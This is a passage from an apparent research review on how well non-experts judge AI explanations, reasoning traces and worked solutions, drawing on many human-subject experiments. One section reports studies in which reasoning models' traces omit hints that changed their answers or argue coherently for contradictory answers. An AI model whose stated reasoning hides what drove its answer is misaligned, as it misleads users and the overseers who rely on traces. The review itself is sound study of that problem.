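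In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice, and they were more accurate when the advice came with an explanation. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people could have become more accurate just by following it more often. They overrode its wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, so there is no sign that explanations made them better at spotting errors. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which AI predictions improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

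*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict these results. The researchers showed 208 non-experts an AI's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. Participants could use the verdict or do more research. They used 39.5% of wrong verdicts when the AI explained them and 35.5% when it only restated them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to overreliance when people have access to the evidence.

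But a rise of 4 points is about the same size as the one in the Theta experiment without sources. With fewer than 300 judgements in each group, the study couldn't have distinguished an effect of that size from chance. The table below compares this study with the other experiments that tested answers with and without explanations, including the one-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested on exam problems. The d′ values are calculated from the published percentages.

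| Experiment | Change, right answers | Change, wrong answers | d′ without explanation | d′ with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no sources | +11 points | +5 points | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, with sources | +7 points | +9 points | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Warren and colleagues | +3 points | +4 points | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | +14 points | +5 points | 0.2 | 0.5 |

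People accepted wrong answers more often with explanations in every row, but the increase was never more than 9 points. Discrimination varied much more between experiments than between answers with and without an explanation. It was highest in the study by Warren and colleagues, where most people opened the documents, although the AI's displayed certainty and the option of further research may also have helped. But participants in that study opened all the documents less often when they had explanations (55% to 57% of the time, compared with 83% without them).

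*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer exception. Explanations from a newer model helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones on LSAT problems, though not on visual puzzles. Explanations can therefore inform people as well as persuade them, at least when readers can follow the argument.

Some evidence also suggests that better models' mistakes are harder to spot. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), AI raters judged answers from seven language models using the justifications that came with them. The raters tended to be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from more accurate models, and the difference was mostly on wrong answers. The raters' verdicts matched those of human readers only moderately well. If people have the same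 difficulty, experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o may underestimate how often readers accept the mistakes of current models.

Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 undergraduates on competition mathematics. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference too small to mean much in so small a group. They were also not really novices, since they judged most answers correctly without a justification.

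### Why acceptance rises

People may take any explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even meaningless explanations increased trust. In their own experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answers when it gave no explanation. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from suspicion of unexplained answers, which chatbot users rarely see and may take for a malfunction. But the presence of an explanation doesn't seem to be all that mattered, because contradictory explanations worked less well than consistent ones.

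Another possibility is that people read explanations without checking them. Participants in the Theta experiment spent 1.08 minutes on a right answer with an explanation and 1.05 minutes on one without, which suggests they didn't examine the extra paragraph very carefully. Si and colleagues found that people spent about as long on ChatGPT's wrong explanations as on its right ones. In the comments that Bansal and colleagues analysed, only 5% of people who had seen explanations mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

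Marusich and colleagues displayed their explanations word by word to discourage skimming, but reliance on wrong predictions still increased, so skimming can't be the only cause. Lack of knowledge also matters. Some of the fact-checkers wrote that they had trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

A third account is that once a coherent story shows readers how an answer might be true, they stop considering how it might be false. This fits the sharp fall in follow-up questions, the smaller number of documents opened, and the lower agreement with contradictory explanations, which don't form a coherent story. When Si and colleagues supplied a rival story, people agreed less often with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, but also less often with its right ones.

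The used-car experiment suggests that coherence can persuade people even when it does not indicate accuracy. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two separate price assessments, one based on a car's photographs and the other on its specifications. People followed the AI more when they could see that the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not they did. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions.

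None of these experiments was designed to separate the three mechanisms, and more than one may contribute. The results best fit the idea that readers notice whether an explanation is internally consistent but seldom compare it with anything outside the text. Such readers would sometimes catch the mistake about Brazil, because the explanation contains the numbers that refute it. They would find the mistake about the extension reel much harder to catch, because nothing else in the explanation contradicts the false step.

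## Does showing the model's step-by-step reasoning help?

The explanations in these experiments were mostly short passages that argued for a single answer. A reasoning trace might give readers more to judge by, because it often includes false starts, corrections and expressions of doubt. If the trace behind the advice about the extension reel kept changing its answer on whether coiling matters, even someone with no electrical knowledge could see that this step was uncertain. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, describe this hope and add that developers train models to reason in order to get better answers, not to persuade anyone. But they also cite older research in which longer, more elaborate messages persuaded people more easily. The experiment by Palod and colleagues was too small to settle the question.

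### A larger experiment with traces and summaries

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 US adults to solve ten logic problems like those on the LSAT, with a chatbot beside each problem. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per problem and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked before answering. The researchers chose problems so that the chatbot would get five of the ten right.

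One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw a short summary of its reasoning with each answer. A third watched its full reasoning appear and could then press a button to reveal the answer. Afterwards, everyone rated the chatbot and estimated how many problems they had solved.

| Shown to participants | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate | Trust (1 to 5) | Enjoyment (−3 to +3) |
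|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 | 3.61 | 0.73 |
| Answer and summary of trace | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 | 3.83 | 1.31 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 | 3.80 | 1.32 |

Summaries made people trust the chatbot slightly more and enjoy it more, but did not help them solve problems. With almost 190 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in average scores was about −0.4 to 0.2 problems, so the summaries are unlikely to have raised the average by more than a fifth of a problem. This is probably the most relevant comparison for ordinary users, since most commercial chatbots display summaries.

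People who saw the full trace solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer. Anyone who copied all of the chatbot's answers would have scored 5, so any points above 5 must come from the five problems the chatbot got wrong. On average, people who saw only the answer must have solved at least 1.18 of those five (24%), and trace readers at least 0.46 (9%). The true figures could be higher, because people may have lost points by rejecting right answers. The average scores therefore don't show whether the trace led people to accept more wrong answers or to reject more right ones.

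The traces also came from a different model. Fernandes and colleagues used GPT-5 for the answers and summaries, but GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so they used a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the third group. Both models scored 5 out of 10 on these problems, but the small model's writing may have been less clear or its mistakes more convincing. The button was another difference between the groups. The researchers expected it to encourage people to think before they saw the answer, so they consider their estimate of the harm conservative. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the trace, the model and the button. The evidence that summaries don't help is much stronger than the evidence that full traces do harm.

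Fernandes and colleagues report that people overestimated their performance most when they saw full traces. All three groups estimated that they had solved about eight problems, and they were about equally confident in their individual answers. Trace readers overestimated more because they solved fewer problems without realizing it.

In every group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores. Confidence in individual answers was only 5 to 7 points higher, on a 100-point scale, when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Fernandes and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which penalise people for being confident in wrong answers or doubtful about right ones. On average, all three groups did worse than someone would by setting the confidence slider to 50 every time.

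People who enjoyed the chatbot more also tended to overestimate their scores more. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistook the ease of reading fluent text for a sign that they were doing well. Thinking they had done well could also have made people enjoy the chatbot more.

Participants' comments suggest that many trace readers did little checking. About 35% of trace readers described the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of summary readers. Only 21% of trace readers and 29% of summary readers said they worked out their own answer before comparing it with the chatbot's reasoning. Another 10% of trace readers found the trace a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it.

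### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

People respond to bad reasoning when the flaw is easy to see. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people a chatbot's answers to six factual questions, each with a step-by-step rationale. Half of the rationales contained a deliberate flaw. In the published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed rationale first puts Miami in California, then puts it on the Atlantic and still reaches the correct answer, no.

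People accepted 94% of answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. The researchers also varied how certain the chatbot sounded by ending some rationales with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question." People accepted 96% of answers after a confident sentence, 84% after a hesitant one and 91% with neither. The confident sentence appeared equally often after sound and flawed rationales, so it did not indicate quality. Yet the 12-point gap between confident and hesitant wording was larger than the 8-point gap between sound and flawed reasoning.

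It made no significant difference whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or only when people clicked a button, although each format had only about 23 participants. Sun and colleagues' experiment had no condition without a rationale, so it can't support their claim that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale.

The answer about Miami was right, so anyone who rejected it because of the mistake about California would have been wrong. The experiment therefore shows that people are sensitive to bad reasoning, but not that reading the reasoning protects them from wrong answers. The researchers also avoided specialised topics, and many participants probably knew where Miami is, which could explain why most accepted the answer despite the flaw. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), in which researchers planted errors in reasoning chains, similarly found that people's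 trust mainly followed their agreement with the verdict.

### When the reader knows something the model does not

Non-experts often have information that the chatbot lacks. For example, the person in the garage may already have noticed that the cable feels warm. Chen and colleagues tested whether people still use such information after seeing the AI's reasoning. They asked 752 participants to predict whether 40 job candidates would be hired, using ten earlier decisions as a guide.

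For the first 20 candidates, participants were given the same education and experience ratings as the AI. For the other 20, they were also given a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the outcomes. They knew the AI did not have this rating. Participants made one decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and another afterwards, and earned money for each correct decision.

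One group saw a message that the AI was thinking, then only its recommendation. A second group also saw one line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all reached the same recommendation. The researchers edited both versions of the reasoning from the trace of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so participants saw summaries rather than raw traces.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
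|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from extra knowledge | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Showing people the AI's reasoning raised their agreement with it by one or two points when they had the same information as the AI, and by about four points when they had more. The personality ratings made everyone more accurate, but people who saw the reasoning improved less. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning makes people rely less on their own knowledge.

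The effect is small, since even the group with extensive reasoning gained 15 points from the extra rating. Reasoning also made people slightly more accurate in the first half of the experiment, because following the AI was usually a good policy when neither side knew more. These participants therefore had less to gain, which explains some of the difference.

The length of the reasoning made no difference to agreement, which fits the idea that people treat the presence of reasoning as a sign of competence. But in this experiment, even a careful reader could not have found the AI's mistakes by checking its steps. When the AI went wrong because it lacked the personality rating, its reasoning could still be sensible given the information it had. To catch such mistakes, people had to remember the missing rating and give it enough weight. They did this less well when they saw the AI's reasoning,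 even though the researchers had told them exactly what the AI did not know.

### What a trace reveals about the model

A trace could still be useful if it showed people how the model works, since that might help them predict when the model will go wrong. To learn this from a trace, readers need to understand which parts of it affected what came next. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether they do.

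The researchers treated each sentence of a trace as a step. To find out whether an earlier step affected a later one, they deleted the earlier step, kept everything else before the later one, and had the model write the later step again. If the new version had a different meaning, the later step depended on the deleted one. They turned off randomness in the model's word choice so that only the deletion could change the result. Another language model compared the two versions' meanings, and the researchers kept only clear cases.

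Eighty university graduates saw 50 full or partial reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had produced while solving simple school maths problems. Each trace had one step marked as the target, and participants had to pick which of four earlier steps it depended on. They even saw how the target would have begun without the step it depended on.

Participants chose the correct step 29% of the time on average, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same step, but that step was correct only 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on those from Qwen-3, so people may find some models' traces easier to interpret than others.

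One question was about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target step was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence with a plan instead of a fact. An obvious choice is the earlier step that restates the problem, including the sprint length, but deleting that step changed nothing, presumably because the model could still find the length in the problem itself.

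This shows that people are poor at predicting how a model will continue its text. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model got its answer, because deleting the remark might have changed the next sentence without changing the final answer. It is also weak evidence about whether they can judge the argument. A reader who picked the restatement of the problem had correctly identified what supports the claim about 60 metres, and could easily check that James runs 540 metres a week.

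In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a more practical test. They showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. For example, a volunteer might see GPT-4's answer on whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer for a sports car. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Some explanations were step-by-step reasoning, and others were justifications written after the answer.

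With the explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the added confidence may have come from considering the same question a second time. Hong and Roth interpret the result as a modest improvement. In their examples, explanations seemed to help when they included a general rule that also applied to the new question, and to help less when the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. On questions that reversed an assumption in the original, volunteers predicted correctly only 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

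### Do traces reveal what influenced the answer?

Even a reader who interprets a trace perfectly can be misled if it leaves out something important. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested for such omissions by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful trace should have mentioned the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the traces mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

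Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each of the 498 questions came with different hints that all pointed to the same wrong option. In one hint, a Stanford professor supposedly favoured that option. In others, the model had supposedly chosen it before, or the answer supposedly came from a stolen answer key.

Overall, 69.7% of the hints that changed an answer were acknowledged in the traces. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. The stolen answer key was acknowledged 79.4% of the time, but the model's supposed earlier choice only 35.5% of the time.

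Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. He suggests three reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and he used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition clearly matters, because when Young applied a second classification method to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. His companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), traces this disagreement mostly to whether mentioning the hint is enough or the reasoning must depend on it. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing models within a study, but not as general rates of faithfulness.

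Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. In a rougher keyword search, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. People who see only the final answer and its explanation would therefore usually miss an influence that the trace reveals. A summary of the trace might mention the hint or omit it, depending on how the developer produces the summary.

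Models' stated reasoning can also be unfaithful on ordinary questions, without planted hints. Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues asked models questions in pairs, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The researchers found preliminary evidence that a bias towards "yes" or "no" had determined the answers.

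The rate was as high as 13% for some models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The test detects only one kind of contradiction, so the traces may have been unfaithful in other ways. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports many other unfaithful traces in cases without planted hints, including some that leave out important parts of a model's decision. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the research as showing that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, but far from perfect.

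### An unfaithful trace can still contain a good argument

If a chatbot warned against using the coiled reel only because its training data often repeats that warning, a correct explanation of the physics would be unfaithful, but it would still give the reader a good reason to unwind the cable.

Models can also make a mistake in the written steps and still reach the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases where the model apparently corrected the mistake internally without writing the correction down. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct, across several datasets and models.

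In Young's experiment, the hints pointed to wrong options, so a trace that argued for the hinted answer had to contain a false premise or a bad step. Someone who knew the subject could have found the flaw without knowing about the hint. Faithfulness matters more to readers who can't check the steps. They can only take the trace as a sign that the model worked carefully towards its answer, much as Goldman's novice infers expertise from the way someone argues. If something other than the reasoning in the trace determined the answer, and the model wrote the argument to fit, the trace isn't evidence that the model worked carefully.

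## Can novices find the mistake in a worked solution?

Long before chatbots existed, researchers in mathematics education studied how well students can check the steps of an argument, because students learn much of their mathematics from written proofs and solutions.

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were taking their first course on proofs. Each student spent about an hour on one theorem: for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. For example, 36 is a multiple of 3, and so is its square root, 6. The students first tried to prove the theorem themselves, and two succeeded. They then read four arguments that earlier students had handed in as proofs, of which only argument B was valid, and judged whether each one proved the theorem.

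| Argument | What is wrong with it | Students right at first | Students right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many algebra mistakes, and no good reason for the conclusion | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| B | Nothing | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| C | Goes from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3" without giving a reason | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| D | Assumes that n is a multiple of 3 and shows that n² is one too | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

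Argument D proves the converse, which is the theorem with its "if" and "then" parts swapped. This is like trying to prove that everyone who works in a hospital is a doctor by pointing out that doctors work in hospitals.

On first reading, the students made 15 of the 32 judgements correctly, got eight wrong and said they were unsure about the other nine. Selden and Selden say the students would have done about as well by chance, which is a little harsh, because they were right in 15 of the 23 cases where they gave a definite answer. However, in all eight mistakes they accepted an argument that did not prove the theorem.

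Students mostly noticed small, local mistakes. Five pointed out bad notation in argument A, such as n² = 9n², and most spent a long time on a line that contained four errors but did not affect the conclusion. Only two students recognised that argument D proved the converse of the theorem, the same two who had proved the theorem themselves. Another student still accepted D at the end and wrote that it was the easiest of the four for her to understand. Eight students are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is discouraging for non-experts, who by definition could not have produced the solution themselves.

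By the end of the interviews, 26 of the 32 judgements were right. Selden and Selden think the students improved because the interviewer, who also taught their course, encouraged them to keep thinking. The interviewer never told them whether an argument was valid, but some of the questions helped. One student at first accepted argument D, then thought silently for 30 seconds and rejected it because its last line was about a different number, m. She identified the deeper problem, that the argument started in the wrong place, only after the interviewer asked where the m had come from. People who read a chatbot's answer on their own have to think of such questions themselves.

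### How experts and novices read a proof

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University while they judged six short arguments, including the four above. Arguments A, D and a new one about prime numbers contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these three every time. The students accepted them in 28 of 54 cases (52%), not much less often than they accepted the valid argument B (61%).

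The mathematicians disagreed about the other three arguments. Five of the 12 rejected B, and one of them complained that its ingredients were in the wrong order. Five accepted C, but only four of the 18 students did. The step that C skips is true, because any prime that divides n × n must also divide n. Some of the mathematicians may have thought this too familiar to state. So whether a missing step counts as a mistake depends partly on what the reader already knows.

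The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took, but students spent 55% of their time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for mathematicians. Both groups looked at the formulae for about six minutes in total, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which usually state how the lines of a proof are connected. Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often (79 times per argument, compared with 53), mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines.

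Inglis and Alcock suggest that the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the often unstated reasons why one line follows from another. To test this, they counted how often people reading the argument about primes looked back from one line to the line before. Mathematicians did this about 15 more times at places that needed a warrant than at places that didn't, while students did it 5 more times. But the argument had six places that needed a warrant and only two that didn't, so people who reread more everywhere would show a similar pattern. The experiment also can't show that the students would have judged better if they had read like mathematicians. Inglis and Alcock propose testing this by training students to explain each line to themselves, a technique that has helped people learn from texts in other subjects.

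The argument about primes shows how hard it can be to notice a single false premise. It is meant to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5 and 13 do. One step is the claim that every number with this remainder is divisible by a prime with the same remainder. This is false for 9, which leaves a remainder of 1 but is divisible by no prime except 3. Eight of the 18 students accepted the argument, although they all knew enough arithmetic to test the claim on small numbers.

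### What it takes to notice a mistake

Some mistakes require much more knowledge to notice than others. Suppose someone in London has a weekly call with a colleague in New York, and asks a chatbot when to dial in during March. The chatbot gives three steps:

1. New York is five hours behind London.
2. The call starts at 9 a.m. in New York.
3. Adding five hours to 9 a.m. gives 2 p.m., so dial in at 2 p.m. every week in March.

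This solution misses a case. American clocks go forward two or three weeks before British ones, and during that time New York is only four hours behind, so the call starts at 1 p.m. in London.

If the third step had added six hours and given 3 p.m., it would have contradicted the first step. A reader could notice this by comparing the two lines, without knowing anything about time zones.

If the first step had put New York six hours behind, and the third had also added six, the solution would have been consistent but based on a false premise. A reader would have to know the real time difference or look it up to notice this. A suspicious reader would at least know what to look up, because the claim is written in the solution.

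The missing case is harder to find. Someone who looked up the time difference in February would see that the first step was right, and the other steps would look right too. To find the mistake, readers have to know that the two countries change their clocks on different dates, and think of this while reading a solution that never mentions clock changes.

*Critical or Compliant?*, by Eunkyu Park and colleagues, compared similar types of mistake. The researchers showed each of 800 American crowdworkers a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether someone had behaved acceptably. Some saw clean reasoning. For others, the researchers had removed an important step, made one step contradict the rest, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual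 or logical error.

| Reasoning | Said there was an error | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong | d′ (overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | – |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 0.7 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 1.4 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 1.5 |

Each d′ value measures how well people distinguished one type of flawed reasoning from clean reasoning. People noticed contradictions and invented details about equally often, but they missed most omissions.

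Invented details were probably easier to notice here than in a chatbot's answer about medicine or law, because participants could compare each detail with the picture, much as they could compare two contradictory lines. Non-experts have nothing similar to check a false premise about a drug or a statute against, so the 66.3% is weak evidence of how often they would notice one.

People reported more errors of every type when the verdict was wrong, meaning that it differed from the usual moral judgement about the situation. But they also reported many more errors in clean reasoning, and for contradictions d′ was lower with wrong verdicts (1.5) than with right ones (1.9). So a verdict they disliked seems to have made people readier to report an error, but no better at telling flawed reasoning from clean. Their suspicion was reasonable, since an argument for a wrong conclusion usually has a flaw.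 Non-experts often can't use this clue, because they don't know that the conclusion is wrong.

Tone also affected how often participants reported errors. They did so in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording discourages people from examining the reasoning. However, these averages appear to include reasoning without errors, so confident wording may also have reduced false alarms.

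Omissions were the most common flaw when Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine reasoning from six models. Telling people to look for missing steps might help, but it might also cause too many false alarms, since every short argument leaves something out. When the researchers gave an AI checker a general instruction to find errors, it detected 31% of the omissions. When they told it to look for missing premises, it detected 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the clean reasoning.

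### Planted errors in AI solutions

Two experiments with easier problems found much higher detection rates. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes. They had GPT-5 solve problems in school arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and present the reasoning in six formats. They kept only the problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, then planted one error in some of the solutions. Participants had to say which step was wrong, if any. The table shows four of the formats.

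| Format | Chosen as favourite | Planted error located | False alarms on clean solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Participants' preferences were less at odds with their performance than Lim and colleagues suggest when they emphasise that people preferred a format that made errors harder to find. That format, plan-first, was the most popular, but only by 13 votes to 11. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 participants chose plain steps and only 6 chose the plan. Participants also rated plain steps highest for ease of understanding and for how much they would rely on them.

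Each participant checked each format only once, and some solutions had no errors, so every percentage in the last two columns comes from a few dozen judgements at most. The difference between 95.5% and 57.1% is still probably too large to be due to chance, but the differences in false alarms could be. Lim and colleagues suggest that added structure can hide errors or draw attention away from them. That can't be the whole explanation, because people located errors nearly as well when the solution was split into smaller questions, which is also highly structured.

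The experiment's design may also have raised the rates. Participants saw the same problem six times in a row, once in each format, and only some of the versions contained an error. Anyone who had just read a correct version could compare the next one with it, which people using a chatbot can't normally do.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better display would help people check solutions. In the study, 125 undergraduates were each given ten solutions to arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. One problem was to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. One group read the solutions as ordinary text. Another saw an interactive graph in which lines connected each quantity to the quantities used to calculate it. Two other groups saw interactive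 versions of either the text or simplified computer code.

With ordinary text, participants judged 73.5% of solutions correctly and located the wrong step 66.1% of the time. With the graph, these figures rose to 85.6% and 85.2%. Participants took 58 seconds per solution with the graph and 65 with text, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The first pair of figures is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A participant who called every solution wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Each person also saw only one correct solution, so the experiment is a poor measure of how often people see errors that aren't there. The figures for locating the error are more informative. The solutions had four to seven steps, so someone picking a step at random would have been right at most a quarter of the time,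 and even the people reading ordinary text did far better than that.

Most of the graph's benefit may have come from two features that all three interactive versions shared. They placed a summary of the problem next to the solution and gave each quantity its own colour. People who saw interactive text with these features located the error 79.3% of the time, an improvement about two thirds as large as the graph's. Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy between the three interactive versions. The colours and the summary make it easier to see where each number came from, so they may help students make the kind of connections between lines that Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians seemed to look for unprompted.

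### Why the exam problems were so much harder

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read full traces for difficult exam problems rejected only about 45% of the wrong answers. Several differences probably explain why detection rates for planted errors are much higher.

Most importantly, everyone in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues had taken a mathematics course beyond high school, so they could work out the area of the bathroom themselves and see where the solution went wrong. They were therefore not novices on these questions. For the exam problems, most participants had no answer of their own to compare with the model's.

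The researchers had also planted a single error in each flawed solution. If they change one number and leave the others alone, the wrong step may no longer fit the lines around it, which readers can notice. A model's own mistake may instead carry through the later steps, so that they agree with it. It may also be a mistake that readers would make themselves.

*VArsity* (2025) describes an exercise in which thirty students on a power engineering course examined ChatGPT o1's solution to a problem about reducing the current that equipment draws for the same useful power. ChatGPT had made three errors. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. On average, students found 56% of the errors. One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and then didn't know how to continue. These students were studying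 the subject and knew they were supposed to find errors, so people without any training would probably find fewer.

Being told to look for errors also makes a difference. Park and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, and they reported one in 69% of the contradictory cases. Kim and colleagues only asked participants to answer questions with an AI's help, and these participants agreed with about 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. The two experiments used very different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many people who could find a contradiction don't look for one. Zhou and colleagues' participants had another reason to stay alert, because almost every solution they read was wrong.

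### Mistakes that nobody has announced

Students who use a chatbot as a tutor usually get no warning when an answer is wrong, and they are often learning the material for the first time. *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024) reports on an AI assistant that answered people's questions about a video lecture. Most participants said they noticed no incorrect answers, and nobody pointed out an error in their messages to the assistant. Experts later judged 97.6% of the answers factually correct, so many participants may not have received a wrong answer. But the lecture was mostly new to them, and the researchers think users probably did not recognise the factual errors that occurred.

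Students also rarely reported errors in *WIP* (2025), a work-in-progress paper about an AI tutor for electrical circuits. After the first homework, the researchers asked students whether the tutor's feedback was useful. About 91% of the 66 responses said that it was helpful, and only one reported errors in it. Another student complained that the tutor had marked an answer wrong even though it matched the one the tutor gave as correct, a contradiction that anyone could notice without understanding circuits. The small number of complaints could mean that the tutor made few mistakes or that students missed them.

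*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on answers to statistics exams and distinguished errors that students would easily notice from errors that they probably wouldn't. Most students would notice if the feedback rejected "0.30 euros" because the expected answer was "30 cents", or mentioned birds and fish when the question was about owners of dogs and cats. These errors waste time and frustrate students, but a confident student might learn something from working out what went wrong.

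The researchers were more worried about wrong explanations that sound convincing. They found six pieces of feedback that discussed two measures of correlation, Pearson's and Spearman's, without mentioning that Spearman's is suitable for ranked data. A student could notice this omission only by already knowing what the feedback should have taught. The researchers did not test how many students would notice either type of error, but if students do tend to miss convincing errors, surveys that ask them whether they saw any mistakes will make AI tutors look more accurate than they are.

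## When do lay readers recognise good reasoning?

Readers who miss the flaw in a bad solution may still recognise a good one. Someone who can't solve a crossword clue can often see that the answer fits once a friend explains it. The most optimistic account of lay judgement comes from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think people assess others' arguments much better than they produce their own.

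In Mercier and Sperber's theory, people reason mainly to argue with one another. A speaker wants to convince, so they look for reasons that support their own side and tend to settle for the first ones that come to mind. A listener wants to learn from good arguments without falling for bad ones, so they have to be more careful. In a 2018 interview with ProSocial World, Mercier and Sperber called the production of reasons "biased and lazy" and the evaluation of other people's reasons much more objective and demanding. If they are right, a non-expert who can't find an answer may still be able to recognise a good argument for it.

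### A puzzle that most people get wrong

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this with a short logic puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda. Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is any married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

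Most people choose "cannot be determined", because the puzzle leaves out whether Linda is married. But the right answer is yes:

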